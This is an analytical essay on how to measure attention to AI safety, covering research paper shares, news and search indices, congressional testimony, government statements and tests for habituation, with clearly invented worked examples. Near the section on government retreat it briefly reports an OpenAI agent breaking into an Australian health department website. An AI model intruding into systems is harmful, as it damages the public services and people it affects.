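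This is one person's impression, and the post gives no criteria for a substantial paper. The topics of the papers are stronger evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about one of four topics close to catastrophic risk: controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. That is 1.3% of safety papers and 0.04% of all papers at the ten conferences.

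*How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3% of its safety papers. Its count is higher partly because it includes 2026, but the difference also suggests that classifiers are much less reliable for small topics than for safety as a whole. By either count, these topics are a tiny part of the field.

One reply is that the rest of AI research has plenty of insubstantial papers too. Discounting all such papers would lower safety's share only if a larger proportion of safety papers were worthless, and it would weaken the upward trend only if safety papers had been getting worse relative to other papers. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This suggests that other researchers find safety articles useful, though the compiler could answer that chasing citations is the problem.

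The topic count is also too strict as a measure of useful work. It leaves out interpretability, which is the largest topic in both narrow counts and might help people detect a deceptive model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also covers conference papers but not workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

The objection seems right about what the papers achieve, but it is much weaker against the claim that their number has multiplied. Paper counts are reasonable evidence of how many researchers have taken up safety topics, but very little evidence of how much protection the research provides.

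### Safety's share of what AI companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Each institution received a fraction of the credit for a paper based on how many of its authors worked there. Safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

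These shares are easy to miscalculate from the published tables. One table lists 255 company papers on safety and reliability and 1,272 under "All Generative AI", but the 1,272 do not include the 255. Dividing 255 by 1,272 therefore gives the ratio of safety papers to the other papers, 20%, rather than safety's share of the total.

Whether companies or universities look more concerned with safety also depends on the definition. The definition used here is broad, covering bias and privacy as well as the behavior of advanced models. When Strauss and colleagues counted only papers on high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI, such as medical applications, misinformation and persuasion, the companies' share fell to 4% and the universities' to 6%.

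Databases can miss all of a company's papers. OpenAlex, the main database in the study, contained no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected them from the company's website. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the German engineering firm Bosch, with 93, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

There is less evidence on how the companies' shares have changed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers, based on their titles. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

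The result for Anthropic is doubtful. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the analysis left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes many safety posts. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work there over time, safety's share of the main site would fall even if the company was publishing more safety research overall. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share compared with the other two companies.

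Secrecy is a bigger problem for all three companies. Suppose a company publishes all its research, 20 safety papers and 80 other papers a year. If it then keeps half of the other papers secret to protect its products, safety rises from 20% to 33% of its publications, although its research has not changed. Something like this may be happening, as Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

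Companies also keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may not want to help competitors or show attackers how to get around their safeguards. But the reader who raised Google DeepMind's scientific work also said that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. If that is right, safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of all the companies' research, and the published share could rise simply because the companies became more secretive.

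## News, search and political attention

Attention is harder to count than papers. Google Trends shows how popular a phrase such as "AI safety" was relative to other searches, not how many people searched for it. The main news databases often give a topic's percentage of all stories. Many charts of public attention therefore show a share, even when the axis is labelled "interest" or "volume".

### How a search index can fall while searches rise

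Google Trends uses a sample of searches. For each point on a chart, Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on the chart becomes 100 and the others are relative to it, according to Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data*. A separate report for advertisers gives actual search volumes.

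The invented figures below are for the same month in three successive years.

| Year | Searches for "AI safety" | All searches | Searches per million | Index on a chart of years 1 and 2 | Index on a chart of all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 100 billion | 3.0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 360,000 | 150 billion | 2.4 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,200,000 | 200 billion | 6.0 | n/a | 100 |

From year 1 to year 2, searches for "AI safety" rise by 20% but all searches rise by 50%, so the index falls from 100 to 80. The peak in year 3 then reduces these values to 50 and 40, which makes it risky to combine the old and new charts. Someone who compared year 2's 80 on the first chart with year 3's 100 on the second would think that interest had risen by 25%, when the phrase's share of searches had grown 2.5-fold and the number of searches for it 3.3-fold.

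A rising Google Trends index is better evidence of how the number of searches changed than a falling one. If a term's index rises and total searches have not fallen, the number of searches for that term must have risen. Kraus notes that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly on Google Trends after ChatGPT's release, so their number almost certainly rose too. When an index falls, the number of searches may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

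Searches for rare phrases are especially hard to track. Google Trends shows a term with very few searches as 0, and it adds random noise to protect privacy, which is most noticeable for unpopular terms. A small spike in searches for a technical phrase may therefore be noise. The index also doesn't count questions people ask chatbots. If people interested in AI were the first to switch from search engines to chatbots, the index for AI topics could fall even if interest did not.

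### Why news databases divide by all stories

GDELT, a project that monitors online news worldwide, reports a topic's volume as a percentage of all the articles it monitored in the same period. The project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* explains that total news output varies greatly with the time of day, weekends and holidays. A raw count of stories about AI risk would probably dip every weekend just because outlets publish less.

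GDELT users can request both the number of matching articles and the total. If they ask for a smoothed series, GDELT smooths only the matching count, so dividing it by the total gives distorted percentages.

Media Cloud, an academic archive of more than 1.8 billion news stories, gives both measures for each day: the number of stories that match a search and their percentage of everything the chosen outlets published. The raw number depends partly on how well the archive is working. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive tracks almost 150,000 news feeds, but only about half respond with valid data. Repairing a thousand feeds would add stories about AI risk to the archive even if journalists had written no more of them.

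Percentages don't fully solve this problem. If the repaired feeds belonged to local papers that mostly cover sports and crime, AI risk's share of the archive would fall, again without any change in what journalists wrote. A fixed list of outlets avoids both errors. Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner took this approach in a guide to measuring media attention, counting monthly stories from 12 national and regional sources with 90 keyword searches. If each outlet on a fixed list publishes about as much as before, the number of stories on a topic and their share of the news rise and fall together.

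### All news, AI news and news about AI harms

Even with perfect data, anyone calculating a relative measure has to choose what to divide by. In the invented example below, the number of stories about AI safety doubles in a year.

| AI safety stories as a share of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | 100 of 1,000,000 (0.01%) | 200 of 1,000,000 (0.02%) | Doubled |
| AI news | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 200 of 40,000 (0.5%) | Halved |
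| News about AI harms | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | Unchanged |

The share of all news articles that cover AI safety shows whether the topic is taking up more of the public's attention. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures this share for AI risk, using the full archive of the Wall Street Journal. The share was low before 2016, and the paper describes AI risk as a prominent and persistent topic since then.

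Dividing news coverage of AI's dangers by all AI news shows how much of the conversation about AI is about its dangers. This share can fall because journalists have lost interest in the dangers, or because they have started writing about AI's effects on stock prices, schools and film studios.

A harm's share of news about AI harms shows only how much coverage it gets relative to the others. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), societal risks accounted for 50.6% of 16,312 articles and existential risks for 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles. If there had been twice as many articles about societal risks, the same number of articles about existential risks would have made up only 4.8% of the total.

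The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts reported harms into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage has fallen over time.

### Counting AI incidents

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give yearly figures for both the number of stories about AI risk and their share of AI coverage. The closest source is the OECD's monitor, which tracks AI incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and AI hazards, in which one plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models read summaries of the AI-related events and pick out the incidents and hazards. They then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.

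According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the same system, reports that the number of incidents is rising while the rate relative to all AI events "remains stable".

The OECD's published figures allow only a rough estimate of the share of AI events that are incidents or hazards. Its monitor analyzes about 1,000 AI events a day, and the methodology page puts the number of incidents and hazards among them at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, or 1% and 3%. The higher figure fits the recent data better, since the monitor's total rose from about 18,935 around November 10, 2026 to about 19,565 around December 2, or roughly 29 a day. Some of the additions may be older cases, because the OECD is also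 reclassifying its archive.

If the lower figure is out of date, incidents and hazards have tripled. Their share of AI events could also have fallen only if the number of events more than tripled, from 1,000 a day to over 3,000.

The monitor is a poor measure of attention to AI safety for several reasons:

- It counts events, not articles. A break-in that leads every front page counts once, as does a scam that a single local paper reports.
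- Its definition of harm is very broad. Entries from November 2026 include Norway's limits on new data centers, 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, and a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted. He got them back.
- It mixes single incidents with composite stories about wider trends, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out.
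- The OECD replaced older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024. Until it has reclassified all its earlier cases, part of any trend across that date may come from the change of method.

TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a separate collection that relies on volunteers, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of increased media coverage. A growing number of reported incidents may reflect more reporters covering AI, more harm, or both.

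Companies' annual reports provide clearer absolute and relative figures, though they measure managers' attention rather than journalists'. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 28 reports mentioned AI risk in 2020 (2.8% of those it examined) and 643 did in 2025 (41.2%). The number rose 23-fold, more than the 15-fold rise in the share, because the collection grew from about 1,000 reports to 1,561.

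Over the same years, the share of reports in this collection with general or ambiguous mentions of AI rose from 12.2% to 56.1%. Mentions of AI risk grew faster. For every 100 reports with general or ambiguous mentions, there were 23 that mentioned AI risk in 2020 and 73 in 2025, about three times as many. Many of those risks may be to the company's own business rather than to the public, so the rise is only weak evidence of concern about AI safety.

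### Does other AI news crowd out safety?

The best argument for using shares is that attention is limited. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every public arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu described the public agenda as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. On this view, AI safety loses attention if the number of stories about it stays constant while coverage of rival subjects grows, because readers have no more time than before.

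For example, Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020) tracked local news across the United States and found that 32% of stories between February and September 2020 mentioned the coronavirus. In late May the share dipped sharply in every state as outlets turned to the police killing of George Floyd, although the virus had not become less dangerous. Coverage had already been declining slowly for two months before the dip and kept declining afterwards, so the competing story explains only part of the fall.

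The limited-attention theories support measuring safety coverage as a share of something limited, such as the space on a front page or a reporter's working week. AI news has no fixed size, so it can grow by taking space from other subjects, and safety coverage can grow with it. Safety's share of all news equals AI's share of all news multiplied by safety's share of AI news. In the invented example above, AI's share of all news quadrupled from 1% to 4% while safety's share of AI news halved, so safety's share of all news doubled.

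The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found a strong increase in reporting on AI, most of it positive and focused on economics. If most of the added stories were also positive and focused on economics, safety's share of AI news probably fell. Whether its share of all news fell depends on how much AI coverage grew.

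Crowding out is more plausible inside a small group. A newspaper with two technology reporters may have to choose between a story about a safety test and one about a company's stock market listing. As long as its staff stays that size, safety's share of its AI stories is a reasonable measure of its priorities.

### Witnesses before the US Congress

Congressional testimony on AI doesn't fit the zero-sum view well, even though each hearing has room for only a few witnesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, counts 5 people who testified at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The report's summary gives both this roughly twentyfold increase and a fall in academics' share of witnesses to 15%.

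The count of 5 witnesses is for 2017 alone, but the starting share of 26% covers 2017 and 2018 together, because the shares are for whole two-year Congresses.

Academics made up 26% of witnesses in 2017 and 2018, industry 13%, government 35% and others 26%. These shares probably represent 23 or 31 people in total, the two smallest totals that produce all four percentages after rounding. The next possible total, 46, would require 41 witnesses in 2018, which is unlikely because there were only 18 in 2022.

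| Witnesses | 2017 and 2018 together | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 6 or 8 (26%) | 15 (15%) |
| Industry | 3 or 4 (13%) | 38 (37%) |
| Government | 8 or 11 (35%) | 10 (10%) |
| Other, including nonprofits | 6 or 8 (26%) | 39 (38%) |
| Total | 23 or 31 | 102 |

Congress heard from 3 or 4 academics a year at the start and 15 in 2025, a four- or fivefold increase, while their share of witnesses fell by more than 40%. The yearly number of government witnesses roughly doubled, although their share fell most. The total of 102 witnesses in 2025 was seven to nine times the yearly average for 2017 and 2018, a smaller increase than the twentyfold headline figure.

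Both the number and the share of academics testifying fell in 2025 compared with the annual average for the previous Congress. Academics made up 25% of witnesses in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and 131 people testified in 2023 alone. Even if nobody had testified in 2024, that Congress would have heard from about 33 academics, an average of more than 16 a year, and the true average must have been higher. The claim that academics are losing their voice in Congress therefore holds for the period since 2023, but not for the period since 2017.

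Witness counts don't directly measure attention to AI safety, since a professor may testify about farm robots while a nonprofit's witness may warn of catastrophe. General AI governance drew the most witnesses between 2017 and 2025, with 113, followed by national security and defense with 74. Both subjects could include AI safety along with other issues. The "other" group, which includes the nonprofits that campaign on AI risk, grew from 3 or 4 witnesses a year to 39.

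### Are governments retreating from AI safety?

Kraus argued in August 2025 that liberal democracies were turning away from AI safety in international forums. Kraus compared selected documents and events, which can show a change of tone but not its size. An ideal test would count mentions of safety and of opportunity in the same kinds of government documents every year, but nobody seems to have done this.

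His strongest case is the G7. Its 2023 code of conduct called for investment in safety research and for tests of whether AI models could replicate themselves. The main worries in its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity were pressure on power grids and the risk that some people would be left out of the technological revolution. Attention to safety therefore fell in absolute terms, not just relative to talk of opportunity.

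Stanford HAI describes what appears to be the same 2025 statement as a commitment to coordinate on AI safety and risk management. Kraus's word count is more reliable here because anyone can check it.

The starting year also affects how government attention appears to have changed. By Kraus's own account, the G7's statements on AI from 2016 to 2018 were mostly enthusiastic, and its focus on risk came after ChatGPT. Compared with 2018, the 2025 statement looks more like a return to normal than a retreat. But the leaders did ask industry to address safety, among other issues, in their 2018 document, so the 2025 statement covered safety less even by that standard.

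The interpretation of some of the other evidence depends on how safety is defined. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. This was a cut to safety work under a broad definition, but not under one limited to catastrophic risks, and it may have left the institute more time for its other work.

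The number of AI-related laws passed by American states, by contrast, rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. These include California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Kraus mentions new state laws but considers such efforts "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". That is hard to apply to state legislatures, which passed a record number of AI-related laws in 2025, though it may be true of summits and joint statements.

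Counts of AI laws include more than safety laws, though. Montana's 2025 law protects a "right to compute" and limits how far the state can restrict the use of AI. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, of which 28 came from the Executive Office of the President. One of those 28 was the order that replaced President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI and told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under it. Because this method counts orders that revoke earlier rules, the total can rise even as safety rules are repealed.

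G7 leaders therefore did retreat from safety in their statements between 2023 and mid-2025, but the available counts cannot show whether governments as a whole paid less attention to it. An article from August 2025 also cannot show that the change was permanent. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, according to the OECD monitor.

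## What would show habituation

If each new AI model brought a smaller increase in safety work than the one before, that would fit habituation but would not be enough to show it. Psychologists also check whether the weakened response recovers after a pause and whether a different stimulus still produces a response. Some of these checks work for institutions, but others require conditions that are rare in the AI industry.

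### The behavioral criteria

*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers infer habituation from a weakening response only after ruling out changes in the senses or muscles. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that turns its head toward a ringing bell but stops after many rings. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn toward it, which would show that the cat was neither deaf nor too tired to move.

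In 1966, the psychologists Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation. A group of researchers reviewed the list about 40 years later, and Rankin and colleagues published the result in 2009. They made minor changes and added a tenth characteristic, that some effects can last for hours, days or weeks. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, summarizes the revised list. These five characteristics matter most for AI:

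- If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers.
- The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a different one still produces a response.
- A different stimulus can also bring back the response to the original one, as the mouse did. This is called dishabituation.
- The response declines faster when the stimulus comes more often.
- It also declines faster when the stimulus is weak. A very intense stimulus may cause no decline at all.

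Recovery after a pause rules out permanent damage but does not distinguish habituation from fatigue, because a tired muscle also recovers with rest. A strong response to a different stimulus, without any rest, is better evidence against fatigue, since an exhausted animal would respond weakly to everything.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) applies the same reasoning to eating. People work less for one kind of food as they receive more of it, either because they are full or because they are used to it. In several experiments, a new food restored their effort, which is hard to explain if they were simply full.

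It is less clear how different the new stimulus has to be. According to Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, the 1966 list included the spread of habituation to other stimuli, while the revised list emphasizes specificity. Both can be true, since a cat that ignores one bell will probably ignore a similar bell but not a barking dog.

### What carries over to institutions

The specificity check carries over best. If donors stop reacting to new chatbots but react quickly when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, they evidently still have the money and staff to respond. A shortage of either then doesn't explain why they stopped reacting to chatbots, and habituation is a good candidate.

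The recovery check needs a long pause between stimuli, and AI companies no longer pause for long between releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reports that the major companies released a leading model every 38 days in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in 2026. Habituation should therefore be stronger now than in 2023, but it is also harder to detect. In the six months after a release, companies would make about 5 more at the 2023 rate and about 23 more at the 2026 rate, so nobody can say which one prompted a new safety grant.

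The intensity of the stimulus also varies. An experimenter can ring a bell at the same volume each time, but AI companies release new models largely because the new models are more capable than the old ones. If the gains in capability get larger with each release, a constant safety response is weakening relative to them. If the gains get smaller, the response may shrink without weakening in this relative sense.

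The biggest difference is how long the responses last. A cat turns its head for a second, but a safety team hired after one model release is usually still working when the next one comes. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and had no reason to set up another after each later model. A count of new institutes would therefore fall after the first wave even if governments were as worried as ever.

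Public attention fades faster, so it is easier to compare with an animal's response. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several warnings from people who left AI companies. Jan Leike's resignation post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Before Coxon's post, an observer could have concluded from the other two that the public was getting used to such warnings.

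The view counts do not show a steady decline, though they cover different lengths of time and the three men were not equally prominent. Lichtenberg suggests that growing opposition to data centers had made the public more receptive. Most Americans had come to oppose data centers in February and March, around the time of Sharma's post. If Lichtenberg is right, the case resembles dishabituation, because anger about electricity prices and construction revived the response to an old warning.

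Another explanation Lichtenberg offers is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first. Coxon's post might therefore have spread just as widely without any change in people's sensitivity to AI risk, and view counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

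### When a weaker response is reasonable

Habituation can be a sensible response to evidence, though people often treat it as a failure of judgment. Gershman's example is *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when something touches them. Closing them protects the plant but interferes with photosynthesis. *Mimosa* reopens during rain. If it stayed closed through every rainstorm, it would lose a lot of photosynthesis to protect itself from raindrops.

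In Gershman's model, an organism estimates how intense a stimulus is and responds according to the probability that the true intensity exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((estimate − threshold) / uncertainty)

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the threshold is 10, the organism's estimate is 8, and its uncertainty (the standard deviation) is 4, the probability of danger is 31%. If repeated exposure leaves the estimate at 8 but reduces the uncertainty to 1, the probability falls to 2%, and the organism stops reacting.

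The same learning has the opposite effect when the estimate is above the threshold. With an estimate of 12, reducing the uncertainty from 4 to 1 raises the probability of danger from 69% to 98%. Psychologists use the term "sensitization" for a response that grows with repetition. Repeated AI releases could therefore make people calmer or more alarmed, depending on what they learn from the releases.

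If new AI models cause no catastrophe for years, people may reasonably become more confident that models of that kind are safe. In Gershman's model, though, the more two stimuli differ, the less experience with one matters for the other. The harmlessness of early chatbots is weak evidence about AI agents that can break into computer networks, so someone who stays calm about those agents for that reason is probably making a mistake.

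### Two releases, measured several ways

Whether a response seems to weaken can depend on the choice of measure, as this invented example shows. In the months after one AI release, safety staff grow from 400 to 500 and industry staff from 40,000 to 44,000. After a release some years later, safety staff grow from 1,000 to 1,150 and industry staff from 120,000 to 150,000. The later model's capability gain is half that of the earlier one.

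| Measure | Earlier release | Later release | Apparent change in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff added | 100 | 150 | Grew by half |
| Growth of safety staff | 25% | 15% | Shrank |
| Safety's share of industry staff | Rose from 1.00% to 1.14% | Fell from 0.83% to 0.77% | Turned from a rise to a fall |
| Safety staff added per unit of capability gain | 100 | 300 | Tripled |

All four measures are correct, but someone could cite the growth rate or the share to argue that habituation has occurred, or either of the other two to argue that it hasn't.

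The comparison depends heavily on the size of each capability gain. The later release was only half as large an advance as the earlier one, so even the growth rate rises per unit of gain, from 25% to 30%. If the later gain was instead between 0.6 and 1.5 times the earlier one, the response per unit grew when measured in people but shrank in percentage growth.

There is a reasonable case for measuring the field's growth either by the number of people added or as a percentage. Existing safety organizations do much of the hiring and training, so a field of 1,000 can probably absorb more recruits than a field of 400, and percentage growth accounts for this. But if most recruits are outsiders who decide to change careers after seeing a powerful new model, there is no obvious reason for their number to depend on the size of the field, and the number of people added is the better measure.

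### Why a falling share is weak evidence

The main objection to using safety's share as a test of habituation has four steps:

1. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so a test has to compare each response with its stimulus.
2. A capability release can produce two responses, more safety work and more commercial investment in AI.
3. Safety's share depends on both, because its growth equals the growth of safety minus the growth of the industry.
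4. The share can therefore fall because the commercial response has become stronger, even if the safety response is as strong as ever.

Suppose safety staff grow by 10% after each of three equally large releases, while the industry grows by 5%, then 10%, then 20%. Safety's share rises by 5% after the first release, stays the same after the second and falls by 8% after the third. The safety response was the same each time, so this pattern only looks like habituation. The share changed differently after each release because the industry grew at different rates. The natural denominator for measuring habituation is the size of the stimulus, which for AI is the gain in capability.

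Only step 2 needs evidence, since step 1 is a definition, step 3 is simple arithmetic, and step 4 follows from the others. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked public companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in AI use. Over the five days around releases by leading AI companies, the most exposed firms outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard influences on returns. Releases by other developers had less effect.

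This is only indirect support, and the adjusted result is borderline statistically significant. Releases also explain only part of investors' enthusiasm. When Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases, the most exposed firms still did better, by 0.34% a week instead of 0.60%.

Some releases have the opposite effect on share prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, recounts how the Chinese model's low reported costs led investors in January 2025 to expect less demand for computing infrastructure. Shares in chip and data center companies fell sharply. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was priced close to leading models when it came out in July 2026, and its release mainly hurt rival Chinese AI companies.

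But a few days of share prices are weak evidence about investment. The four big technology companies increased their capital expenditure by 66% in 2025 despite the shock from DeepSeek, which supports the general idea that capability progress attracts money. The objection does not require every release to attract investment, since a cheap model that led companies to cancel data centers would also distort the ratio.

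### The case for the share

Defenders of the share can reply that it shows priorities. If a society responds to each jump in capability by spending another $100 billion on building AI and another $100 million on making it safe, it may well have grown used to the danger. The large investment is then part of the evidence, and dividing by capability gain would hide it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar suspicion about AI companies. Critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when the companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

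The reply is right about priorities, at least where one person or board controls both safety and capabilities spending. If a company's board responds to every release by adding far more to its capabilities budget than to its safety budget, safety's share of the increase is good evidence of what the board values. It is weaker evidence of what a society values, because no one controls both kinds of spending across a society.

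Habituation requires a response that used to be stronger, so even clear evidence that safety is a low priority does not show it. A society that put 0.1% of its new AI money into safety after every release would have been neglectful from the start, but its response would not have weakened.

The share can also fall while fear stays constant. Someone who gets a large raise and spends most of it on vacations may be just as afraid of fire as before, even though insurance now takes a smaller part of the household budget. Similarly, companies will invest more in AI if it becomes more profitable, whether or not they have changed their minds about its risks. The priorities argument would be much stronger if the same people also rated the danger lower after each release.

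### How large was the stimulus?

Dividing by capability gain requires measuring it, and the leading companies disagree about the best way to do so. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, to give companies a common basis for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among for the next piece of text, so lower is better.

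Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but points out that it describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could release a far more capable product with no improvement in perplexity. The measured stimulus would then be zero, and the response per unit of gain would be undefined.

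This omission could be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies' private models.

Even with a single measure, the units can change the answer. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two contain the same information. Suppose perplexity fell from 10 to 9 with the earlier release in the example and from 5 to 4.5 with the later one. Measured in perplexity, the later gain is half as large, so the number of safety staff added per unit of gain tripled. Measured in loss, the two gains are equal, because both are 10% falls in perplexity, and the number of staff added per unit of gain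 rose by half.

People also respond to the progress they notice. *Behind the Curtain* reports that many Americans who hear that AI will transform their lives look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. A model that is much better at research mathematics may alarm mathematicians but leave most other users unmoved. Their indifference would not be habituation, because they would barely have been exposed to the stimulus.

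### Other reasons for a weak response

A response can also seem weak because it is late. A foundation may need months to approve a grant, and the recipient may need several more to hire anyone. If safety staff usually grow nine months after a release, a count taken at three months will show almost no growth. Delay should make the response later but not smaller, so it can show up in counts that cover a longer period.

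Limited capacity is the institutional equivalent of fatigue. If a foundation's ten grantmakers can each handle 15 grants a year, it will approve about 150 grants however worried they are. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact, even after changes that sped up its grantmaking. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder in this position could become more alarmed with every release while its grants grew more slowly.

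Some people act before a release. According to *Behind the Curtain*, the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance, so their employees can change jobs or warn donors early. In the two-release example, suppose 60 people had joined the safety field before the later release because they knew what was coming. The count of 1,000 before that release would already include them. Excluding them, safety staff would have grown from 940 to 1,150, or by 22%. Most of the apparent weakening from 25% to 15% would then be a timing error.

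These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which outsiders could check.

| Explanation | Unfilled jobs and waiting proposals | Reaction to a very different AI event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No unusual backlog | Strong | Weak before and after the release |
| Limited capacity | Growing backlog | Also weak | Spread out as staff catch up |
| Delay | Temporary backlog | Strong but also late | Normal size, later than expected |
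| Early action | Backlog may appear before the release | Depends on whether anyone saw it coming | Part of the response comes before the release |

More than one explanation can apply at once. A funder with a large backlog may still be getting used to AI progress, but the backlog would hide this by keeping the number of grants steady.

### Why Coefficient Giving expanded in 2026

The field's largest philanthropic funder has published its reasons for expanding, which are some direct evidence of what it was responding to. The head of its AI safety grantmaking says many experts now expect transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) sooner than before, possibly within a few years. His own expectations changed largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of leading AI companies, and his daily use of AI.

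That is close to the opposite of habituation. Frequent exposure to new models made him more concerned, which psychologists would call sensitization. The funder's commitments for 2026 are on course to be almost three times those of 2025. These stated reasons come from one funder, in a post that also recruits staff and encourages applicants, so they should not carry too much weight. Still, a funder that had stopped reacting to new models would be unlikely to cite faster progress as a reason for giving more.

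Coefficient Giving's other reason, which has less to do with danger, is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready to use the donations well. Because organizations need time to hire and plan, it values money they receive today more than money they receive in two years. It is also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, where advances in AI are a much less obvious reason to give more.

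The funder's biosecurity grants, a rough comparison, grew slightly faster than its AI safety grants in 2025. In 2026 they had already more than doubled when the funder made its announcement, so they could match the growth it expects in AI safety for the full year. Part of the growth in AI safety grants may therefore reflect a general expansion. But some biosecurity work is a response to AI, so the comparison may hide part of the response to new models.

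The mention of revenue growth complicates the objection to commercial denominators. If rising revenue is one of the things that alarm a funder, it is part of the stimulus, and comparing grants with revenue makes some sense. The comparison should then be between their growth rates. On a logarithmic scale, grants grew about 48% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in 2025 and 84% as much in 2026, so each 1% rise in revenue went with a rise in grants of about 0.5% in the first year and 0.8% in the second.

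By this measure, the response became stronger even as the ratio of grants to revenue fell. The 2026 revenue figure is from August, but the response would fall back to its 2025 level only if the two companies' revenue reached about $260 billion by the end of the year. Two years of data from one funder cannot establish a trend, but they do show that the response can strengthen while the ratio falls in real figures as well as in invented ones.

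### A test that could decide

In a good test, researchers would publish their definitions before looking at the results. They would have to specify what counts as AI safety, which organizations to include, which releases count as major, and how long after each release to look for a response. Otherwise, as the two-release example shows, they could report either growth or decline by choosing the measure afterwards.

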